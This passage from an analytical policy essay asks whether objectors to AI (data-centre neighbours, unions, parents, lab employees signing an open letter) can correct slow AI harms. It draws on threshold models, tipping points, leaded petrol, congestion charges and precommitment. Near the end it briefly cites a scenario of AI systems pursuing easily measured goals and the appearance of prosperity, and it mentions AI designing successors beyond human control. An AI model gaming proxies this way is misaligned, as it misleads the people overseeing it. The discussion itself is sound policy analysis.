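The people most likely to object are those who bear the burdens of AI and get little pleasure from it. People who live near data centres are the clearest example. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) counts 46 local votes against development in 2026 and one in favour, with four more due in December. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) lists complaints about noise, emissions, water, electricity and the cost of new infrastructure. Six days after the midterms, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause on data centres until June 2027. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces some of these campaigns partly to Black environmental organisers who had already been fighting pollution for years.

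A few hundred residents can be enough when the law gives them a way to act. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the council passed two ordinances authorising up to $55 billion in bonds for data centre projects, and residents forced a referendum on each with 425 signatures.

Workers are less certain to object. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) reports that members of the New York Times Guild rallied in May 2026 for stronger protections against AI, as well as for better pay and health care. But a union representing nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale found that AI is shrinking the workforce without mass layoffs, which it calls "passive automation", according to *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026). If an employer doesn't replace people who leave, nobody loses a job, and the people who would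 have been hired never find out. Unions don't always side with the objectors either. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders have embraced AI and met resistance from their members.

Parents worry about products that their children enjoy. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the AI companion company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Other families sued too, and in November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and journalists had also been asking questions, but a handful of people helped to force a major change in a product with millions of contented users. This is the best AI example against the prediction, although the change, like Australia's age limit, did not restrict adults' access.

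People who remember how things were before AI can object because they can compare the present with the past. In June 2025, academics in the Netherlands published an open letter asking universities to stop adopting AI uncritically. Lecturers who taught before ChatGPT know what students used to be able to write unaided, but lecturers who had chatbots as students will gradually replace them. Memory can also lead people to defend an AI system, as when the #keep4o protesters compared GPT-5 with a model they had liked better.

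### Insiders and people who opt out

Experts inside AI companies see problems before the public does. On 28 July 2026, employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about AI systems that might design their successors faster than anyone could understand or control. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and the total passed 1,200 within a day. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

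The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't ask any company to slow down now. In Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that the signatories he has talked to want the option of a pause, rather than a pause itself.

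These people are an unusual dissenting minority because their employers agreed with them. OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories are in a similar position to the students who used Instagram but would have preferred that nobody did. Each company would fall behind if it slowed down alone, so the signatories want a rule that covers every company. The letter shows that people who profit from a technology can still ask for limits on it. It doesn't show what employees would do if their company opposed them and they could lose their jobs for signing.

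Some communities refuse a technology together. In April 2023, rabbis of the Skver Hasidic community in New York State forbade their followers to use AI. Amish church districts decide which technologies to allow, and many Amish families share a telephone in a hut outside the house so that it doesn't interrupt family life. Members of such communities are unlikely to start wanting a product they don't use, and a community that keeps its own skills lets everyone else compare life with and without the product.

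But these groups usually seek an exemption for themselves. In 1972 the US Supreme Court excused Amish children from compulsory high school, while other American children continued to attend. Communities that decline AI could preserve an alternative for centuries without changing what the majority does.

### How a protest spreads or stops

Whether a few objectors can bring in others depends on how willing those others are to join. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

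His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to act. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and he means this to apply to strikes and voting as well as riots.

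Granovetter takes people's preferences as given. Adapted preferences fit into his model by raising thresholds. Someone with an acquired want would lose something if the effort succeeded, so they have more reason not to join. Someone with a shifted baseline sees less to gain. Resignation has a similar effect without changing what people want, since a resigned person will join only once enough others have made success look possible.

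A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before they join. Small changes in thresholds can greatly change a protest's size. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 15. About five people will protest on their own, and the protest will grow until nearly everyone has joined. If the average rises to 30, about two will protest on their own and the protest will stop at about four.

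People would also adapt unevenly. In Granovetter's original crowd, suppose the 20 most willing people keep their thresholds while everyone else's rises by five. The 20 join, but the next person now needs to see 25 others protesting, so the protest stops at 20. An observer would see a committed fifth of the crowd and a contented majority, although the next person would have joined if five more people had.

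Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, and this helps protests spread. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran Granovetter's model with a small chance that each person would act too early or fail to act. Without this randomness, and with thresholds averaging a quarter of the group, protests in groups of 1,000 reached only 26% of people on average. With it, they reached everyone within 10 rounds, because in a large group somebody is likely to act early when the protest would otherwise stall. Outcomes in groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

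Adding the same amount of randomness to the bell-curve example would restart the protest when the average threshold is 30 but not when it is 40, so chance can make up for a little adaptation but not a lot. Size therefore helps national movements and hinders objectors in a small office.

Organisers can also reduce the risk of going first. Wait Until 8th, a US campaign to delay giving children smartphones, asks parents to sign a pledge that takes effect only when at least 10 families in the same school grade have signed, so parents who wouldn't refuse alone can still sign. Campaigners could use similar pledges for AI at work or school, where people use it partly because others do.

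### A tipping point near 25%

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a committed minority has to be to change what a group does. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it, and the pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

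The researchers then added confederates who always used a new name. In the five groups with less than 25% confederates, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the other players switched to it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

A quarter of the population is not always enough to overturn a practice. About half of US adults are more concerned than excited about AI, yet its use is not under serious threat. The confederates used the new name every time, whatever the consequences for them, and few people who worry about AI act on their concern so consistently.

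The players also had no attachment to the old name. All names paid the same, so switching became profitable once enough partners had switched. But someone who loves an AI companion gets the same pleasure from it whether or not a quarter of the neighbours have given theirs up. The result therefore applies better to cases where people need to match each other, such as when colleagues expect AI-written reports. Even there, an employer who insists on AI can keep the practice going.

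Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point is higher when people remember more past encounters. They also calculated that if people were biased in favour of the established practice, the minority would have to be only slightly larger. This suggests that attachment to AI wouldn't necessarily make a minority powerless, though a bias in a naming game is probably much weaker than an attachment to an AI companion.

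### The 3.5% rule

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth gives a smaller figure. She found that no government had survived a challenge in which 3.5% of the population took part in a single peak event, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. An estimated 2 million to 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025, according to Harvard Kennedy School, and those protests were among the largest in the country's history.

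Chenoweth has since qualified the claim. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020) calls the figure a description of past movements, not a prescription for future ones. A movement in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as numbers.

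The rule also comes from a different kind of struggle. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's original data covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all trying to overthrow a government or win territorial independence, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, criticises the climate group Extinction Rebellion for applying the rule to liberal democracies when the data concern autocracies and military occupations. Chenoweth also warns that the rule may not hold for movements seeking reform.

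Chenoweth regards the people in the streets as "the tip of the iceberg", because a movement that large usually has many more supporters who stay at home. If most people's preferences had adapted to what AI supplies, the same number of protesters might have little support beyond themselves. A government could then wait for them to go home, or even gain votes by opposing them.

### Objections that people hide

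A minority can look smaller than it is when people hide what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran argues that preference falsification reinforces itself. Each person who hides an objection makes the existing order look more popular, which makes it harder for everyone else to be honest.

The same mechanism can work in reverse. When a few people speak out, those who were only slightly more afraid join them, and speaking honestly becomes less risky for the next group. In Leipzig, the Monday demonstrations grew from a few thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In a 1991 article on the East European revolutions, Kuran cites a poll on whether East Germans had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them.

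Western television had made East Germans somewhat more content, but that didn't prevent a revolt when enough other people were only pretending to be.

Pressure to conform can preserve a practice even as people's preferences change. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory experiment in which preferences changed gradually and participants had to weigh the benefit of leaving a norm against the penalty for not conforming. Many groups kept a harmful norm, but most could abandon it when helped to reach a common understanding of the benefits of change.

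Some AI employees have tried to create that kind of common understanding. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter calling for limits on military AI, written while the US government was pressing AI companies to relax their restrictions. The signers accuse officials of trying to divide the companies, a strategy they say "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Each employee who signs takes a small risk but makes it less risky for the next person to sign.

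Kuran's theory offers hope only where people privately object. People who have come to prefer an AI companion have no hidden objection to reveal when it becomes safe to speak. Kuran also gives a reason to worry about long periods of preference falsification: when people keep an objection to themselves, it drops out of public discussion, and younger people who never hear it are less likely to think of it, so they can come to sincerely accept what older people only pretended to accept.

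Americans openly express doubts about AI to pollsters. Hidden doubts are more likely to surface suddenly in particular workplaces and professions, where an employee who criticises AI may look unwilling to learn.

### Small groups with a lot at stake

In ordinary democratic politics, small groups often beat large ones. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member benefits from a new rule whether or not they campaigned for it, and one person's effort makes almost no difference, so most people leave the work to others. In a small group, each member has enough at stake to pay for a campaign.

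Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion a year each and would be worth $100 a year to each of 200 million people. The public would gain $20 billion a year and the companies would lose $10 billion. But a company could reasonably spend tens of millions of dollars to block the rule, while few people would give up a weekend for $100. On Olson's account, the public can lose even if no one's preferences have adapted.

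In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The AI examples here are this report's additions.

| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's term | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | A union contract that limits a newspaper's use of AI |
| Many | A few | Client politics | A tax break for a data centre |
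| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Compulsory safety tests for the most powerful models |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A charge on all AI use to pay for retraining |

Objectors do best when the harm to them is concentrated. A tax break for a data centre usually passes quietly, but when the neighbours learn they will also face noise and higher electricity bills, they become a small group with a lot at stake, like the company that gets the tax break. That helps explain why local campaigns have won so often.

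Most rules against slow AI failure would fall under what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, since a few companies would pay for them and the benefits would be spread across everyone, including people not yet born. Wilson thought such rules could pass if a skilled campaigner used a scandal to stir up public feeling, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Nader's campaign worked because most people already saw deaths in car crashes as bad, whereas a campaigner against AI companions would have to stir up feeling against something many people love.

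AI companies also have allies among people whose savings depend on AI shares. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those same shares. Even people with no interest in chatbots may therefore have a reason to oppose restrictions on them, because their pensions could fall in value.

Even so, an organised minority can win a ban on a product that many people enjoy. The Anti-Saloon League, which campaigned for a ban on alcohol in the United States, told its supporters to vote for any candidate who opposed alcohol, whatever the party. A small bloc of such voters could decide a close election, so even some politicians who drank voted for Prohibition. The ban took effect in 1920. Nobody had polled the public about it, so its supporters may not have been a minority. The league couldn't keep the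 ban in force, though. Many Americans went on drinking, and the country repealed it in 1933.

### Leaded petrol

American oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because the lead made engines run more smoothly. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly warned that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the public and the government noticed. The government allowed the product, and for the next forty years the leading authority on its safety was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded.

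Kehoe argued that lead in the body was normal because he had found it even in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. But their food and dishes contained lead, so his baseline was already raised. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had worked out the age of the Earth by measuring lead in meteorites, realised that lead from almost everywhere was contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones, and that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. He and his colleagues later used layers of Greenland ice to show that lead in the air had risen steeply in the twentieth century. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

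Motorists weren't demanding a ban on leaded petrol, but a few scientists had established that it caused harm the public couldn't feel. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce lead from the 1970s, cut the permitted amount by about 90% in 1985, and banned it in petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Average blood lead in young American children has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s.

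They had a lot of help. Mass demand for clean air had produced the Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave the EPA its powers, and environmental lawyers sued the agency to make it use them. Car makers wanted unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters, which they were fitting to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. Motorists gave up almost nothing, since their new cars ran just as well without lead and nobody had come to want lead itself.

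The correction also took 60 years from Henderson's warning. If AI harms could become irreversible in half that time, a correction that slow would come too late. The most useful lesson is to measure harm against a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, as Patterson could when he compared living people with such a record.

### An Appalachian valley

*Power and Powerlessness* (1980), by the political scientist John Gaventa, describes a place where objectors lost, the Clear Fork Valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company had bought most of the land there by the end of the nineteenth century. The people were poor, although the valley was rich in coal. Gaventa expected to find anger, but he found very little open protest for most of the twentieth century.

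People had objected at first. Miners in the area tried to organise in the early 1930s, but employers, sheriffs and local courts defeated them. The company and its allies controlled jobs, housing and much of local politics, so a family that protested could lose its home as well as its income. Gaventa argues that people learned from repeated defeats not to try, and over the years came to see their situation as natural or as their own fault. Lukes's theory of power predicts this sequence, in which resignation gradually becomes acceptance.

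In the early 1970s, some residents began to challenge the company over strip mining and its low taxes, after new community groups formed and people found allies outside the valley. So at least part of the old objection had survived, or people could recover it quickly. Scott's view that quiet people are often only waiting for a chance fits this revival better than it fits the four decades before it.

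The two histories differ in who controlled the institutions that could correct the harm. The oil industry strongly influenced research on lead, and Patterson lost funding because of his work, but he could still publish, testify to Congress and find other support. Objectors in the valley depended on the same company for nearly everything. Staff at AI companies are somewhere in between. They can publish an open letter or find another job, but much of the evidence they would need belongs to their employers.

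Neither case involved a product that people loved. Gaventa's miners gained very little from the company and still stopped protesting, which suggests that defeat alone can make a dissenting minority give up. A few failed campaigns against AI might therefore reduce future demand for correction as much as the pleasures of using AI would.

### When employers and states need fewer people

Most of the successful movements in this history depended on powerful institutions needing ordinary people. A strike hurts an employer because production stops, so strikes are among the forces that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

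The effect could be gradual, and hard to see because the right to strike would not change. If people do 90% of a company's work, a strike cuts its weekly output by 90%, and the company will probably have to negotiate. If people do 10%, the company can operate at nearly full capacity until the strikers run out of savings.

Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won contract terms that limit how studios may use AI to write scripts. The studios still needed writers, and the same strike would have had little effect after AI had replaced most of them. Jedlička points out that many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier generations of displaced workers. They will keep that advantage only while their skills are hard to replace.

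Mass protest could lose force for a similar reason. Nonviolent campaigns often succeeded by winning over members of the security forces, some of whom had relatives in the crowd, according to the Commons Library's summary of Chenoweth's work. An automated police force would have no such ties. Its commanders might still change sides, but a protest would have to persuade a few commanders instead of thousands of officers. Nonviolent campaigns had already become less effective before 2020, according to *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, so this would add to an existing decline.

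Some kinds of pressure don't depend on labour. A retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and a court can hear a case from someone with no job. AI's owners also depend more on land, electricity and water as the industry grows, which gives neighbours more to bargain with, although a company can build elsewhere.

Countries face a larger version of this problem. Christiano warns that a state which slows AI down will fall behind its rivals, and this would also weaken the objectors' political case. In *What failure looks like*, the system pursues easily measured goals, including the appearance of prosperity, so the objectors' own country would look poor beside its neighbours. Australia's age limit gave campaigners elsewhere an example to copy, but if a country limited AI and visibly fell behind, opponents of such limits could cite it as a warning.

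How much competition between countries hinders objectors depends on the rule they want. A country that limits children's use of AI companions gives up some sales but no military strength, so objectors can win that kind of rule one country at a time. A country that limits the training of its most powerful models may give up a real advantage, and US companies and officials fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Experts Nolan cites suggest an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with limits on every side and ways to check compliance. A minority seeking such an agreement would have to win in several countries at about the same time, including some where it can't organise freely.

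## Rules that act before or without public demand

A rule can keep working after the public that demanded it has lost interest. American motorists weren't asking for less lead in petrol, but the Environmental Protection Agency could still order a reduction because the public had earlier demanded clean air. If demand for correcting slow AI failure is likely to fade, a society could use the demand it has now to set up rules that will keep working without it.

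### Binding oneself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him until the ship has passed. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster used this story to explain precommitment, in which people limit their future options because they expect to want the wrong thing later.

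Governments can commit themselves in advance in several ways. A constitution can require more than a simple majority to change certain rules. A law can set a date by which parliament must review it. An independent regulator or central bank can make decisions that politicians would find hard to make before an election. A law can also require officials to act when a measured quantity reaches a set level.

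In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes Spinoza's remark that kings follow Ulysses' example when they tell their judges to uphold the law even against the king. But by then Elster had partly withdrawn the old comparison between Ulysses and the state, arguing that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as future majorities, rather than themselves.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has raised similar doubts, which *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out and tries to answer. He argues that Ulysses is one man who will briefly lose his reason, whereas a later majority that rejects a constitutional rule is usually a group of sane people who disagree with an earlier group, and nothing makes the earlier opinion the community's real one. Ulysses's crew also had exact instructions, while judges who apply an abstract principle must use their own judgement.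 Waldron thinks a delay before a law passes would be enough to deal with brief outbreaks of public hysteria.

A delay won't help against slow adaptation, because people will keep adapting during it. Slow adaptation also makes Waldron's point about disagreement harder to answer. In Spinoza's telling, Ulysses later thanked his crew for keeping him tied up. But someone who has lived with AI companions for 20 years may never return to an earlier view of them, so the people bound by a rule may never agree that it was for the best.

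Kis replies that Waldron's objections would also rule out elected parliaments, since representatives are a tiny group who may disagree with the voters and use their own judgement. He argues that people have a reason to bind themselves even if nobody will ever be irrational, because a group can't decide anything until it settles on a procedure, and some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions.

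For AI, this is a reason to prefer rules about how people make decisions to rules that settle the outcome. For example, a law could require a council to draw up one budget without its AI system before renewing the contract. Later councillors could still keep the system, but they would know whether the council could manage without it.

### Triggers that can get used to things

A trigger tied to a measurement can work even if nobody is angry. It can also compare current harm with a fixed record, whereas people's own baseline shifts over time.

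An automatic rule has to measure the right thing. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefits begin when a state's unemployment rate is high and also well above its rate in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer well above the earlier rates. The formula's baseline had shifted, much as people's baselines do, and some states were about to lose the benefits while jobs were still scarce. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare with the rate three years earlier.

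### Sahoo's proposal for AI and culture

Sahoo, who argues that AI could change the very preferences people would use to object to it, has designed a detailed system of advance rules. It starts with an index of human influence over culture, which averages four scores between 0 and 1:

- Production is the share of people's attention that goes to work made mainly by humans.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what people see that a human meaningfully oversees.
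- Participation is the time people spend socialising with each other, as a share of all the time they spend socialising with people or AI.
- Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with the variety of human-made culture in the same country, and can't exceed 1.

In a hypothetical country, AI makes 20% of what people read, watch and hear, so production scores 0.8. Humans oversee 30% of selection, so selection scores 0.3. People spend four hours a day with each other and one with AI, so participation scores 0.8. AI output is 90% as varied as human output, so variety scores 0.9. With equal weights, the index is 0.7. Companies whose AI systems reach enough people would have to report every quarter how those systems affect each score.

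The next step is to require regulators to hold a review if any of the four scores falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months. The companies must then justify their systems, and regulators don't have to prove harm first.

Citizen assemblies would set that number, the weights and the minimum standards. Officials would choose the members by lot, with places reserved for different cultural communities, ages, regions and income groups. Each assembly would have help from independent advisers, work in 18-month cycles and issue mandates that regulators would have to turn into rules. Courts could strike down a mandate that violated basic rights.

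Finally, a company would have to show that a new class of cultural AI product was safe for the culture and get approval before releasing it. An assembly might, for example, require a companion app to disclose that it is artificial, avoid designs that exploit loneliness, and refer users to human help after prolonged dependence. An international body would coordinate the rules and could recommend pauses.

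Nobody has tried any of this, and Sahoo presents his formal results as a proof of concept. Several of the measurements look difficult. A regulator would have to decide whether a song is "mainly" human if the singer wrote the tune and AI wrote the words. Sahoo counts human oversight as meaningful only if staff override the algorithm often enough, so a company could pass by telling staff to override it at random. Measuring participation would require surveys and device logs, which many people would reasonably refuse to share. The ratio would also fail to detect isolation, since someone who spends 40 minutes a day with people and 10 with AI scores the same 0.8 as someone who spends four hours with people and one with AI.

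The diversity score could improve while culture narrows. If AI output is half as varied as human output, the score is 0.5. If human output then loses half its variety while AI output stays the same, perhaps because people copy the AI, the score rises to 1. Sahoo acknowledges that the human baseline may drift and leaves it to the assemblies to adjust the minimum.

The 12-month trigger has the same weakness as the unemployment formula. If the limit is five points and participation falls by four points a year, it can drop from 80 to 40 in ten years without setting off a review. Sahoo's claim that harm to culture can't spread undetected for longer than the trigger's period holds only for harm that arrives quickly. His proposal also includes fixed warning levels, which would reopen an assembly's mandates, and a fixed minimum for diversity. These would detect a slow decline, so they matter more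 than the yearly trigger.

Assembly members come from the same public whose preferences may have adapted. Sahoo addresses this by having them decide before a product spreads, but it is too late to do that for chatbots, which are already in wide use. Approval by class of product may also miss important changes in how people use a product. Several of the companion users Lee and colleagues interviewed had started with ordinary work tasks, so a regulator could approve a chatbot as a writing assistant that people later use as a companion.

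Sahoo also accepts that an assembly may knowingly choose more AI influence, and says the framework must respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it. So the proposal guarantees that someone will ask at set times whether a correction is needed, but not that they will want one.

A more modest version would bind companies. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks ways of sharing decisions about AI with the public from 0 to 5. At level 1, the public only gives advice. At level 4, a company or government commits in advance to start a binding public process whenever a set condition is met, such as the release of a new model. The paper describes existing company experiments as initial steps. In one, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system, and later used one of the resulting clauses to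 train a model that it released. The paper also warns against giving binding power to a badly run process, because that would commit everyone to a poor decision.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

An early rule has another advantage if people get used to rules as well as to products. Stockholm unintentionally tested this in January 2006, when it began charging drivers about €1 to €2 each time they crossed into or out of the centre on a weekday. Few people had asked for the charge, and the mayor had promised not to introduce it. The small Green party had made a trial a condition of supporting the national government, which shows that a minority can get a policy adopted without public demand if a government needs its votes.

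*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote on Stockholm's congestion charge. Its percentages leave out people who didn't know how they would vote.

| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Four months after the charge became permanent | 65% |
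| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |

By 2013 support in the city had passed 70%, according to Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*.

Surprise at how well the charge worked doesn't explain why support rose. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22% and congestion by 30% to 50%, but people's belief in these benefits rose only a little in 2006 and was back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, the share who supported it more than tripled from its lowest point. Self-interest doesn't explain the change either, since support among drivers who paid often rose from 15% to 53%.

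Politics explains some of the change in support. The referendum made up for the mayor's broken promise, the parties that had opposed the charge adopted it, and the government committed the revenue to a new road. Newspaper coverage also became more favourable, from 39% negative and 3% positive articles before the trial to 22% negative and 42% positive once it began. Eliasson thinks people first judged the charge on moral grounds, as an attack on drivers or a defence of the environment, and later as a technical question. The slight differences in the areas surveyed matter little, because support was only about three points higher in the city than in the wider county.

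Another possible explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Before the charge, drivers mind losing the money more than they value the time they would save. Once they are used to paying, they would mind losing the faster roads more than they would value keeping the money.

Many people didn't notice their views changing. In the 2006 survey, 29% of respondents said they would vote yes and had become more positive that year. When asked in 2007 about the same year, only 13% remembered becoming more positive. Drivers also failed to notice about three-quarters of the drop in their own car trips. People who support a rule, or an AI product, may therefore be unreliable in explaining why.

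Stockholm's trial ended on 31 July 2006 and the city switched the charge off, so the 53% who voted for it in September were voting to bring it back. This complicates the idea that people simply favour whatever is in force. *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, contrasts this with Edinburgh, where residents voted before trying a charge and clearly rejected it. The two cities differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the surveys, since Stockholm would probably have voted no in 2005, before its trial.

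Gothenburg offers a better test of the causes because researchers surveyed residents by post before and after the city introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, conclude that support rose mainly because of status quo bias, a preference for the existing arrangement because it exists. None of the rise came from benefits being larger than expected.

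The rise in support didn't last. Support was 27% just before the charge began and about half by late 2014, when most voters in a referendum still wanted to abolish the charge. The council kept it and raised it in 2015 to help pay for transport projects, including an expensive rail tunnel that residents increasingly doubted. By March 2016 support was falling again, which suggests that people can get used to paying a charge and still object to how the money is spent.

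### Smoke-free laws

Indoor smoking bans are closer to the case of AI companions because they restrict something many people enjoy and find hard to give up. Support for the bans rose among smokers themselves.

| Country | Question | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Smokers who support a total ban in pubs | 13% | 46% |
| New Zealand | Smokers who support smoke-free pubs and bars | 22% | 42% |
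| France | Smokers who support smoke-free workplaces | 41.5% | 54.3% after one year, 68.5% after five |

The New Zealand figures, from *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand*, cover only the five months from November 2004 to April 2005. But support among the whole public had been rising since 2001, so some of the increase would probably have happened without the law. In France, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* found that support also rose among non-smokers, from 52.9% to 73.4%. They had no habit to give up, so part of the change may come from cleaner air or a general turn against smoking.

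States and countries may also choose to pass such laws when opinion is already moving. *Population Support Before and After the Implementation of Smoke-Free Laws*, which compared US states from 1992 to 2007, found that states that brought in laws between 2002 and 2007 already had more support for smoke-free restaurants and bars than other states, and that support then rose faster in them. The faster rise suggests that the laws increased support, though states where opinion is moving quickly are also more likely to pass a law.

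Opinion can shift within days of a rule taking effect, which leaves little time for benefits or trends to explain the change. The psychologist Kristin Laurin surveyed San Francisco residents about a ban on selling plastic water bottles, and those who answered on the Tuesday after it took effect were more positive than those who answered the Tuesday before. In Ontario, smokers surveyed again after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios lowered their earlier estimates of how much of their smoking they had done in those places. Smokers surveyed again just before the ban didn't change their estimates. Laurin found a similar shift after Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration, even among people who had wanted another candidate. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), she explains that people make the best of a situation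 once it becomes real.

These were small shifts in what people said, and not every rule wins over its opponents. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the US Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, while the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less. Prohibition lost support after it became law.

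### Why timing matters

If people tend to accept what is already in place, whichever arrangement comes first gains supporters. A limit on how companion chatbots express affection would not affect most adults now, because few use chatbots for companionship. If 40% did, the same limit would change something they were attached to, and they would resist it. Companies benefit from the same tendency when they release a product before there are rules for it.

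A rule can still be passed after a product has been adopted. Australia set an age limit for social media long after children had started using it. Early rules also risk banning something useful, because lawmakers know less about the product. The public may come to support such a ban anyway, so a rule's later popularity is weak evidence that it was wise. For the same reason, an AI product's popularity is weak evidence that people are better off with it.

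Stockholm dealt with part of this problem by trying its congestion charge for seven months and turning it off before holding a vote, so voters had recent experience of both arrangements. A town could do the same with an AI system, or with a rule against one.

### Who decides which preferences count

Eliasson is troubled by his own results. If voters oppose a policy beforehand but support it afterwards, officials could use this as an excuse to ignore them, and he asks what would then stop planners from shaping people's preferences to match their own. The same objection applies to calling someone's fondness for an AI companion an adapted preference, because this allows an expert to discount what the person says and decide for them.

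Rules made in advance also bind later generations, whose values may differ. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. Many voters in the 1950s would gladly have entrenched the laws against homosexuality, and they could have dismissed later acceptance as an adapted preference. Future people may likewise have good reasons to value relationships with AI that seem strange now.

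One reply is to limit advance rules to those that keep reversal possible. A council would have to keep some staff who could set a budget, and companies would have to let users move their data elsewhere. Neither rule depends on a view about how much AI people should want. Waldron's distinction supports this approach, since he objects much more to blocking particular decisions in advance than to settling how a community will decide. But spare staff cost money every year, and a contented public may see that as waste. Deciding which abilities to keep is also partly a judgement about how people should live.

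Lawmakers could also let the rules expire unless a later parliament renews them, so that no generation binds the next for long. The law on discipline in Britain's armed forces has worked roughly this way since 1689. Parliament has kept renewing it, which shows that renewal can become routine. A rule on AI, however, will lapse if public demand for it has faded, which is when its supporters expect to need it most. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by putting an expiry date on the use of the AI system as well. If a council's contract for an AI system ended unless councillors voted to renew it, the work would return to human staff by default, provided the council had kept them.

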